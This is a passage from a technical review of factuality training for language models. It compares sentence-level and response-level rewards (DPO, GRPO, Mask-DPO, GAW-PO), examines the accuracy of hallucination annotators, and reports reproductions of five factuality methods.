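In another ablation, the researchers removed the roughly 10,000 pairs in which both responses had label 1. They conclude that keeping these pairs works better, but the results are mixed. Without these pairs, the share of low-scoring answers rose for three of five models and fell for two, while the average factuality score rose for four.

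### One reward per response, on fresh samples

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* uses GRPO, so the model writes new responses throughout training. A program called VeriScore extracts the checkable claims from each answer and compares them with web search results. The reward for a well-formed response is

$$R(y) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\,y \text{ beats the starting model's answer}\,]$$

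where $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ the number that the search results support. The terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and a language model makes the comparison in the last one. A malformed response gets −1. This $\lambda$ is a weight on detail, unrelated to F-DPO's. With $\mu$ at 0.1, beating the starting model's answer is worth about as much as ten percentage points of precision.

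VeriScore still checks every claim, but only the total reaches GRPO, which subtracts the average reward of the responses to the same prompt.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own most precise responses, each with a chain of reasoning before the answer. They then ran GRPO for one pass over about 4,000 prompts, with four responses to each. The table gives averages over six benchmarks of long factual answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

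| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| GRPO, all three ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| GRPO, all three ($\lambda$ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

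The paper's main result comes from the run that rewarded precision and relevance, with the detail term switched off. The trained model's precision was 23.1 points higher than the untrained model's, and it produced 23% more factual statements even without a direct reward for detail. Unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer.

DPO on whole responses came within 0.3 points of the same precision. The fairest comparison is with the precision-only GRPO run, since precision also decided the DPO pairs. In that comparison, GRPO gained 1.9 points of precision, about four more supported claims and a better win rate. These gains are useful, but one would expect a larger difference if wrong pushes were the main obstacle to precision and fresh samples removed them.

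The win rates show why precision and detail are not enough. In an early experiment, the researchers asked the model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

A checklist can limit this kind of drift. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sample eight responses per question from the base model and keep the important claims that Wikipedia supports as the checklist. During GRPO, part of the reward is the share of these claims that the new response states correctly. They report that rewards based on FActScore alone consistently raise precision but lower recall. The loss of recall is not inevitable, since the precision-only reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* raised the number of supported claims.

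### Why more samples can separate true from false

Suppose $n$ of the $N$ responses to a prompt open with the same sentence. Ignoring the penalty for leaving the reference model, the first GRPO update pushes that sentence by an amount proportional to

$$\sum_{i \text{ with } s} (R_i - \bar R) = n\Big(1 - \frac{n}{N}\Big)\big(\bar R_{\text{with}} - \bar R_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where $\bar R_{\text{with}}$ and $\bar R_{\text{without}}$ are the average rewards of the responses that contain the sentence and those that don't. GRPO raises the sentence's probability if responses containing it score better. With enough samples, the other statements in those responses tend to average out.

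For a rough idea of how many samples this takes, suppose each response has ten claims, half the responses give the right birth year and half a wrong one, and each of the other nine claims is independently true 60% of the time. The right year adds 0.1 to a response's precision, while the other claims vary by about 0.15. A normal approximation gives these chances that the responses with the right year score better on average:

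| Responses to the prompt | Chance that the right year gets the upward push |
|---|---|
| 2 | 68% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 8 | 83% |
| 32 | 97% |

Four responses are only slightly better than a pair, so much of the benefit in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* must come from averaging over many prompts. Sampling more responses, like adding more pairs, can't stop training from penalising a true fact that usually appears alongside errors.

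Training on fresh samples also means that later updates can correct earlier ones. If training wrongly makes a false sentence more probable, the model writes it more often, and later rewards then push its probability down. A true fact that used to appear alongside an error can likewise be reinforced once training removes the error, because the fact then appears in better responses. DPO on a fixed dataset keeps training on the same responses, including errors the model may no longer make. However, each prompt appeared only once in the GRPO run, so any such correction would have had to carry over from other prompts.

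### A reward only for responses without detected errors

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler reward. A program retrieves passages for a response, and a language model reads the response and passages together. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any, so "I don't know" also earns 1. Not splitting the response into claims made the reward two to four times as fast to compute.

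Both responses in the worked pair would get 0, because both contain errors. If the group also contained five other flawed responses and one error-free response, the version of GRPO that Chen and colleagues used, which divides by the spread of the rewards, would give the error-free response an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven −0.38. Within the pair, the response with eight true sentences gets the same downward push as the one with four. But no false sentence gets an upward push unless the checker misses it. The reward therefore avoids wrong pushes in the responses it reinforces but causes more of them in the responses it penalises.

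It also strongly encourages omission. If each claim is independently correct 90% of the time, a 30-claim response passes 4% of the time and a five-claim response 59% of the time. The penalty for diverging from the reference model has to counteract this incentive. When Chen and colleagues made that penalty too weak, the model wrote short, uninformative answers.

With a suitable penalty, the results for Qwen3-8B were good. In the table, AlpacaEval tests general helpfulness, and each middle column is an average over two benchmarks.

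| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| GRPO, VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

In biographies, the binary reward cut the number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. False claims fell from about 21 to 5. The binary reward came close to what sentence supervision is meant to achieve, using only one yes-or-no judgement per response. Mask-DPO lost 28% of the supported claims in its biographies, though with a different model and checker.

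On PopQA, a set of short questions about entities, many of them obscure, the trained model declined to answer 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the researchers told it to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training. Training had made the model better at choosing which answers to withhold but had added almost no factual knowledge. The Mask-DPO results don't show whether the same is true of masking.

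A 2026 test was less favourable. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained several models with both rewards and scored them on five benchmarks using a measure that combines precision with the number of supported claims:

| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
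| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Llama gained about 6.5 points from either reward, but Qwen3-8B, the model in the 2025 experiments, gained almost nothing. The different measure doesn't seem to explain this, because removing three-quarters of the false claims from biographies while keeping the correct ones should also raise the combined score. The binary reward raised Qwen3-8B's biography score only from 39.9 to 40.1. The new runs used different training questions, and the method may also depend heavily on its settings.

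### Weighting tokens by their gradients

GAW-PO, the method of Dutulescu and colleagues, doesn't check facts. It weakens DPO's penalty on parts of the rejected response that seem to support the preferred one. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the log-probability of the rejected response's $t$-th token. The method compares it with a gradient for the preferred response in the same pair, $g_{\text{pair}}$, and with the average over all preferred responses, $g_{\text{global}}$:

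$$s_t = \max\big(\langle g_t, g_{\text{pair}}\rangle,\ \langle g_t, g_{\text{global}}\rangle\big), \qquad w_t = \sigma\Big(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\Big)$$

If $s_t$ is large and positive, lowering the token's probability would also tend to lower the probability of preferred text, so the token gets a small weight. The weighted sum $\sum_t w_t\,\rho(y_t)$ replaces the rejected response's log-ratio in the loss. Preferred tokens keep a weight of 1.

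To reduce the computation, the researchers compute the gradients only for a smaller set of about 160 million parameters attached to the model. They do this once, before training, and it takes about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run.

The fraction in the formula lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. A fully protected token therefore still gets 27% of DPO's direct penalty at the same margin, whereas a sentence mask removes that penalty entirely.

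The weights also depend on agreement with the preferred text, whether or not that text is true. If both responses give the same wrong year, the penalty on the error will probably weaken. If the preferred response gives a wrong year and the rejected one gives the right year in nearly the same context, the two gradients will tend to conflict, and the right year will get a strong penalty. GAW-PO also leaves the upward push on false sentences in the preferred response unchanged.

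In the main experiment, Dutulescu and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B on about 209,000 general preference pairs. GAW-PO averaged 41.99 across 11 benchmarks, compared with 41.02 for DPO. About 70% of that 0.97-point net gain came from one reasoning test and one coding test. On the science test GPQA, GAW-PO scored 29.8, lower than both DPO (33.3) and the untrained model (31.5).

The weights may explain little of the 0.97-point difference, because GAW-PO used a learning rate five times that of DPO. In separate runs with equal learning rates, the two methods performed similarly at high values of beta, a range that includes the 0.1 used in the main experiment.

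DPO and GAW-PO performed differently at lower values of beta. DPO did best at about 0.02 and deteriorated sharply below that. GAW-PO kept improving down to 0.002, the lowest value tested, where it scored higher than DPO did at any beta. The earlier control runs showed that much of GAW-PO's stability comes from a weaker overall penalty.

The benchmarks used to test GAW-PO mostly check a final answer or run a program. None counts the true and false claims in a long answer, so GAW-PO might reduce the suppression of true sentences, but the results can't show whether it does. Gu and colleagues tested two other token-level methods, TDPO and SePO, on factual questions, and both did worse than masking.

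A cruder method leaves common tokens out of the loss for both responses. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, found that 69 kinds of token, mostly function words, punctuation and formatting, made up 55% of the responses in a common preference dataset. Masking such tokens made the gradients of the two responses less alike at every checkpoint they measured, which should reduce how much training on one response affects the other. For Qwen2.5-7B, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 49.7% with DPO to 52.8% with masking. For factual text, masking might concentrate training on names, dates and other content words, but in true and false statements alike.

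### Holding the rest equal

A fair comparison with sentence labels would use the same starting model, prompts, fact-checker and number of sampled responses for each method. Researchers would tune beta and the learning rate separately for each method, since a mask or a token weight also changes the overall strength of training. They would score the results with a different checker and report the numbers of supported and unsupported claims and helpfulness, as well as precision. Ideally, they would do sentence-level and response-level training twice each, once on fixed responses and once on fresh ones.

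None of the studies above does this. The F-DPO paper compares F-DPO's features with Mask-DPO's in a table but doesn't run Mask-DPO, and the GAW-PO experiments have no baseline with sentence labels. Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment, which delivered the same total reward either at the end or sentence by sentence, has the right design but doesn't test factuality.

Luo and colleagues come closest for factual text. Their method labels each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, according to the share of its claims that VeriScore supports. It then trains the model to write both the labels and an answer based on the reliable steps. On the combined score, it beat the binary reward by 3.4 points for Qwen3-8B and 3.7 for Llama-3.1-8B. But GPT-5 had rewritten the training answers to remove unreliable content, which raised their average factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%. The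 other runs did not use these rewritten answers, so the gain could come from the step labels, the rewriting or both.

The online half of the comparison would need little extra labelling. VeriScore extracts claims sentence by sentence, so the training program in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* already checks the claims in every sentence before it adds up the verdicts. A second run could use the same verdicts to reward each sentence separately.

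## How reliable the sentence labels and the reported gains are

Rewarding or masking individual sentences works only if their factuality labels are correct. Labelling errors that cancel out in a response's overall score still change the training signal for each mislabelled sentence.

### How accurate ANAH-v2 is

Mask-DPO gets its labels from the ANAH-v2 annotator, which Gu and colleagues tested on part of the *ANAH* dataset that they had kept out of the first round of training. The annotator was given the question, the sentence and the reference document, and chose one of four labels. It was right 89.55% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 89.24%), compared with 86.97% for GPT-4. The annotator's published accuracies on this test are all multiples of 1/660, so the test probably had 660 sentences, in which case the annotator labelled 17 more of them correctly than GPT-4 did.

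Accuracy for a mask may be slightly higher than 89.55%. A mask needs only true or false, so confusing "Contradictory" with "Unverifiable", or "No Fact" with "No Hallucination", does no harm. But the 89.55% required a vote over repeated annotations of each sentence, and a single pass gave 88.03%.

The reference labels are also imperfect. GPT-4 drafted them and people then revised them, but Gu and colleagues say that people tend to leave such drafts unchanged, so some of GPT-4's mistakes probably remain. ANAH-v2 started from labels made in the same way, so repeating those mistakes may raise its score.

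ANAH-v2 was 81.54% accurate on HaluEval, a set of English questions with correct and hallucinated answers, and 94.44% accurate on HalluQA, a Chinese equivalent. It was not trained on either dataset.

The published results don't break the errors down by label, and that breakdown affects how well a mask works. ANAH-v2 labelled about half of the untrained Llama's sentences false. About one in ten of those "false" sentences is actually true if ANAH-v2's errors fall equally on true and false sentences, or one in five if every error is a true sentence labelled false.

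Choosing the lowest-scoring of 32 responses may make this worse. If a response spends several sentences on something the document omits, they will all fail, and that response is likely to be the rejected one.

### Mixed sentences and missing evidence

Some labels are correct by the annotator's rules but still mislead training. This can happen, as with FactAlign's labels, when a sentence contains both true and false claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on biographies before any factuality training. The model wrote about two claims per sentence, and web searches supported 44% of the claims. If the two claims in a sentence were independent, about half of all sentences would contain one supported and one unsupported claim, and more than half of the supported claims would share a sentence with an unsupported one. Errors tend to cluster, so the real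 shares are probably lower.

ANAH-v2's instructions reserve "No Hallucination" for sentences that agree completely with the reference, so a sentence containing both a true claim and an error should count as false. The mask then removes the true claim along with the error in a preferred response, and the loss lowers the probability of both in a rejected response.

Missing evidence causes a similar problem, since Mask-DPO treats a true sentence as false if the reference document doesn't cover it. Gu and colleagues reduced this problem by having a model write questions that the document could answer in full, but the answers can still include facts that aren't in the document.

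The choice of evidence can change scores a lot. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* checked the same biography claims twice, first against ten web search results per claim and then against the person's Wikipedia article. The untrained model's average precision was 35.1% with the web results and 14.0% with the article. The article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results supported, while nearly all the claims it did support were also supported by the web results.

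A model trained with Mask-DPO could therefore learn to leave out details that reference documents seldom include, and its score would rise even if those details were true. FActScore would not detect this, because it also counts unsupported claims as false. Training could exclude unverifiable sentences without new labels, much as SENTINEL excludes disputed objects.

### Choosing which sentences to check

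Checking every sentence can also distort the score. If a response begins with "Of course." and then gives the release date of the Commodore 64, only the second sentence needs a fact-check. Lin and colleagues therefore had their fine-tuned model judge which sentences needed checking, and computed the factuality reward from those alone. This changed only how they ranked responses for DPO, and they didn't mask anything in the loss.

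It made training less effective:

| Training | Biography FActScore | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No factuality pairs | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Pairs ranked on all sentences | 45.0 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Pairs ranked on fact-bearing sentences only | 42.9 | 25.5 | 36.8 |

The filter removed most of the improvement. Lin and colleagues think the sentence classifier was too inaccurate and added noise to the reward, and they expect a better one could still help. Their explanation is plausible, since the reward doesn't penalise false claims in sentences the classifier wrongly skips.

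ANAH-v2 also first judges whether a sentence contains facts. If it mistakes a false statement for a sentence without facts, Mask-DPO counts the sentence as true and raises its probability when it appears in a preferred response.

### What label errors do to a mask

The best evidence on which way a checker errs is a human audit of VeriScore in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of six models, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims that both labelled for web support. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

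Apply those rates to the worked pair, with one claim per sentence, and treat its true and false sentences as the checker's verdicts. About two of the six "false" sentences in the rejected response (35% of six) would in fact be true, and the mask would still let training push them down. In the preferred response, only about a quarter of one sentence, on average, would be a false sentence that gets pushed up. The expected totals are:

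| | Right pushes | Wrong pushes | No direct push |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Masking | 11.7 | 2.3 | 6 |
| Reversed signs | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0 |

Masking still removes more than two thirds of the cases where training moves a sentence's probability in the wrong direction. Ordinary DPO would penalise about six true sentences in the rejected response, compared with two under masking. But nearly all the errors that remain under masking are penalties on true sentences, which masking is supposed to prevent.

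Reversing the signs works better here than it did when errors were spread evenly over the labels, because most of the pushes it adds are upward ones on sentences the checker accepted, and those labels are reliable. A training method could therefore put more weight on raising accepted sentences than on lowering rejected ones.

These figures are for VeriScore, and Mask-DPO uses ANAH-v2, so they can't be used to estimate Mask-DPO's own error rate. They are also rough, since the published percentages imply that the 65% is based on about 80 claims and could easily be off by ten points. The researchers balanced the sample across VeriScore's verdicts and a second set of labels for relevance, so it differs from an ordinary set of claims.

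The audit also judged each claim only from the retrieved evidence and counted "cannot tell" as unsupported. A true claim for which the search found no evidence therefore counts as correctly rejected. The 35% includes only rejected claims that the retrieved evidence supported, so the share of rejected claims that are true could be higher.

### Five methods rebuilt

Label errors would matter less if the trained models were reliably more factual anyway. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* tested this in 2026 by rebuilding five methods, first in their original set-ups and then on one common model. FLAME and FactAlign train on stored responses. FactGRPO, the researchers' name for the method in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trains on fresh ones, as do two methods designed around short questions:

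- KnowRL uses GRPO and rewards correct answers with 2 points and refusals with 1, while a wrong answer costs 1 point. It also rewards correct formatting and factual reasoning.
- FAITH samples several answers to estimate whether the model knows the answer, writes that estimate into the prompt, and then trains with PPO.

None of the five reproduced completely in its original set-up:

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
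|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biography FActScore compared with standard alignment | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME, helpfulness win rate against standard alignment | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign retrained, change in f1@100 | +24.8 | −2.64 |
| KnowRL's released model, accuracy on attempted questions | 1.92% → 4.56% | 2.00% → 5.71% |
| FactGRPO, change in biography precision | +21.2 | +1.1 |
| FAITH without its retrieval stage, change in precision | +1.20 | +0.33 |

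Researchers who tried to replicate FLAME's results found a factuality advantage less than half as large as the one reported, and they did not reproduce the finding that FLAME leaves helpfulness intact. They had to replace its unreleased reward models and a judge model that had been retired, which may explain part of the difference.

KnowRL's reported accuracy gain was reproduced, but accuracy rose only because the measure excludes refusals. The released model refused 93% of the 500 questions, up from 10% before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

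For the common test, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and tested all the models with the same prompts, judge and claim checker. They used two sets of short questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two sets of prompts for long answers (biographies and the fact-seeking instructions in AlpacaEval). These are the biography results. F1@20 combines precision and recall as FactAlign's f1@100 does, but recall reaches its maximum at 20 supported claims. In the last two columns, only claims relevant to the prompt earn credit.

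| | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant only | F1@20, relevant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 32.5 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 32.4 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 29.1 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 3.6 |

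Across all four datasets, only two results were significantly better than the untrained model's, both on biographies. One was FAITH's precision on relevant claims, which is an artefact of answer length. Its answers averaged three words, and answers that short contain few errors. FAITH's supervised stage had trained it on short answers from quiz datasets.

The other was FactGRPO's 1.7-point gain in F1@20 on relevant claims. This small gain is no longer statistically significant when the cut-off for full recall is raised from 20 claims to 23, the median after adding one more model to the comparison. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO's accuracy was about 18 points below the untrained model's, and FAITH's was about 25 points below.

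### FactAlign with and without general data

FactAlign is the only one of the five that trains on sentence labels, and its two reproductions went in opposite directions. The first tested a model that its developers had released. The researchers compared it with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 190 LongFact prompts and found a gain of 2.68 points in f1@100, with a 95% interval from 1.28 to 4.15:

| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | With FactAlign |
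|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| Unsupported claims | 14.7 | 12.0 |
| Precision | 67.5% | 73.0% |
| f1@100 | 41.5 | 44.1 |

This is a real improvement in factuality, because supported claims rose while unsupported ones fell. Checking the claims against Wikipedia passages instead of web results gave a similar gain of 3.13 points. The gain is well below the 7.3 points that Huang and Chen reported for Llama. Absolute scores aren't comparable, though, because the new test used a regenerated version of LongFact, which alone shifts scores by about 19 points.

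For the second reproduction, the researchers retrained Gemma-2B through all three rounds without the general instruction data that Huang and Chen had mixed in. The model's f1@100 fell 2.64 points, from 42.8 to 40.1. Its answers became shorter and less repetitive, but claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0, and unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones.

Huang and Chen had also seen a slight drop of 0.41 points without the general data. Together, the two results suggest that FactAlign's loss isn't enough without that data.

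Neither reproduction shows how much the sentence labels contribute. The released model combines them with response-level training, general data and repeated sampling, and the researchers didn't train a version without the sentence-level loss. Huang and Chen found in their ablation that removing this loss lowered the score by four points, but that result remains unconfirmed.

In the common test, FactAlign's biography precision was about the same as the untrained model's, and its recall on the AlpacaEval instructions was significantly lower. Training did slightly raise its answers' scores under FactAlign's own reward, which it was meant to increase, but the benchmark scores showed no matching gain.

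### How far the negative result reaches

In the common test, the researchers trained these methods less than their developers had. They trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and froze the rest of the model. They trained each method once, so the variation between runs is unknown. FactGRPO got 400 steps, 11% of the published number of steps, and its reward hardly moved, so its result is weak evidence of how it would perform with full training.

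FLAME had a different disadvantage because its supervised training data came from Llama-2-70B and from people, not from the Llama-3.1 model being trained. Lin and colleagues, who developed FLAME, had warned that training on unfamiliar material can make a model less factual.

Mask-DPO wasn't among the five methods tested. If it had been, a gain as large as the nine points reported for it on biographies should have been obvious, because the test could detect a difference of 1.7 points. The evidence for Mask-DPO's gains comes from the team that developed it, which also built the annotator. The criticisms in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* and *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* aren't based on new runs of it.

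A reproduction of Mask-DPO would need several full-length runs, and people to check a sample of the answers, including the sentences that ANAH-v2 rejects.

### True claims that don't answer the question

Most factuality scores ignore whether a claim is relevant to the prompt, so answers that drift off topic, like the earlier one about Leon Wildes, can score well. In an example from *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the FactGRPO model had no information about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, and instead explained what garden designers do. Its answer received 0.93 out of 1 for factuality. Relevance could add at most 0.1 to the reward, so answering the question would have increased the reward only slightly.

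Such filler appeared in about two fifths of the long answers from every method except FAITH. Repetition can also inflate scores. In another biography, the extractor produced the claim that a woman was a community leader in two nearly identical forms, so it was counted twice.

Giving credit only for relevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the AlpacaEval instructions. These drops are upper limits because the program that checked relevance also removed some relevant claims. In the human audit, it was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

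Filler inflates a reported gain only if training increases it, and the results on that are mixed. On biographies, the untrained model lost the most from the relevance filter, 6.8 points, compared with 4.1 for FactGRPO. On the AlpacaEval instructions, it was the other way round:

| | Precision | Precision, relevant only |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FactGRPO | 62.4% | 47.1% |

FactGRPO's tiny lead becomes a two-point deficit, although neither difference is significant.

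Irrelevant claims probably affect Mask-DPO less. A document about Diego Suarez is unlikely to support a sentence about garden designers in general, so ANAH-v2 would tend to label that sentence "Unverifiable". Using such a narrow reference makes the annotator reject true details, but it also crudely filters out irrelevant claims.
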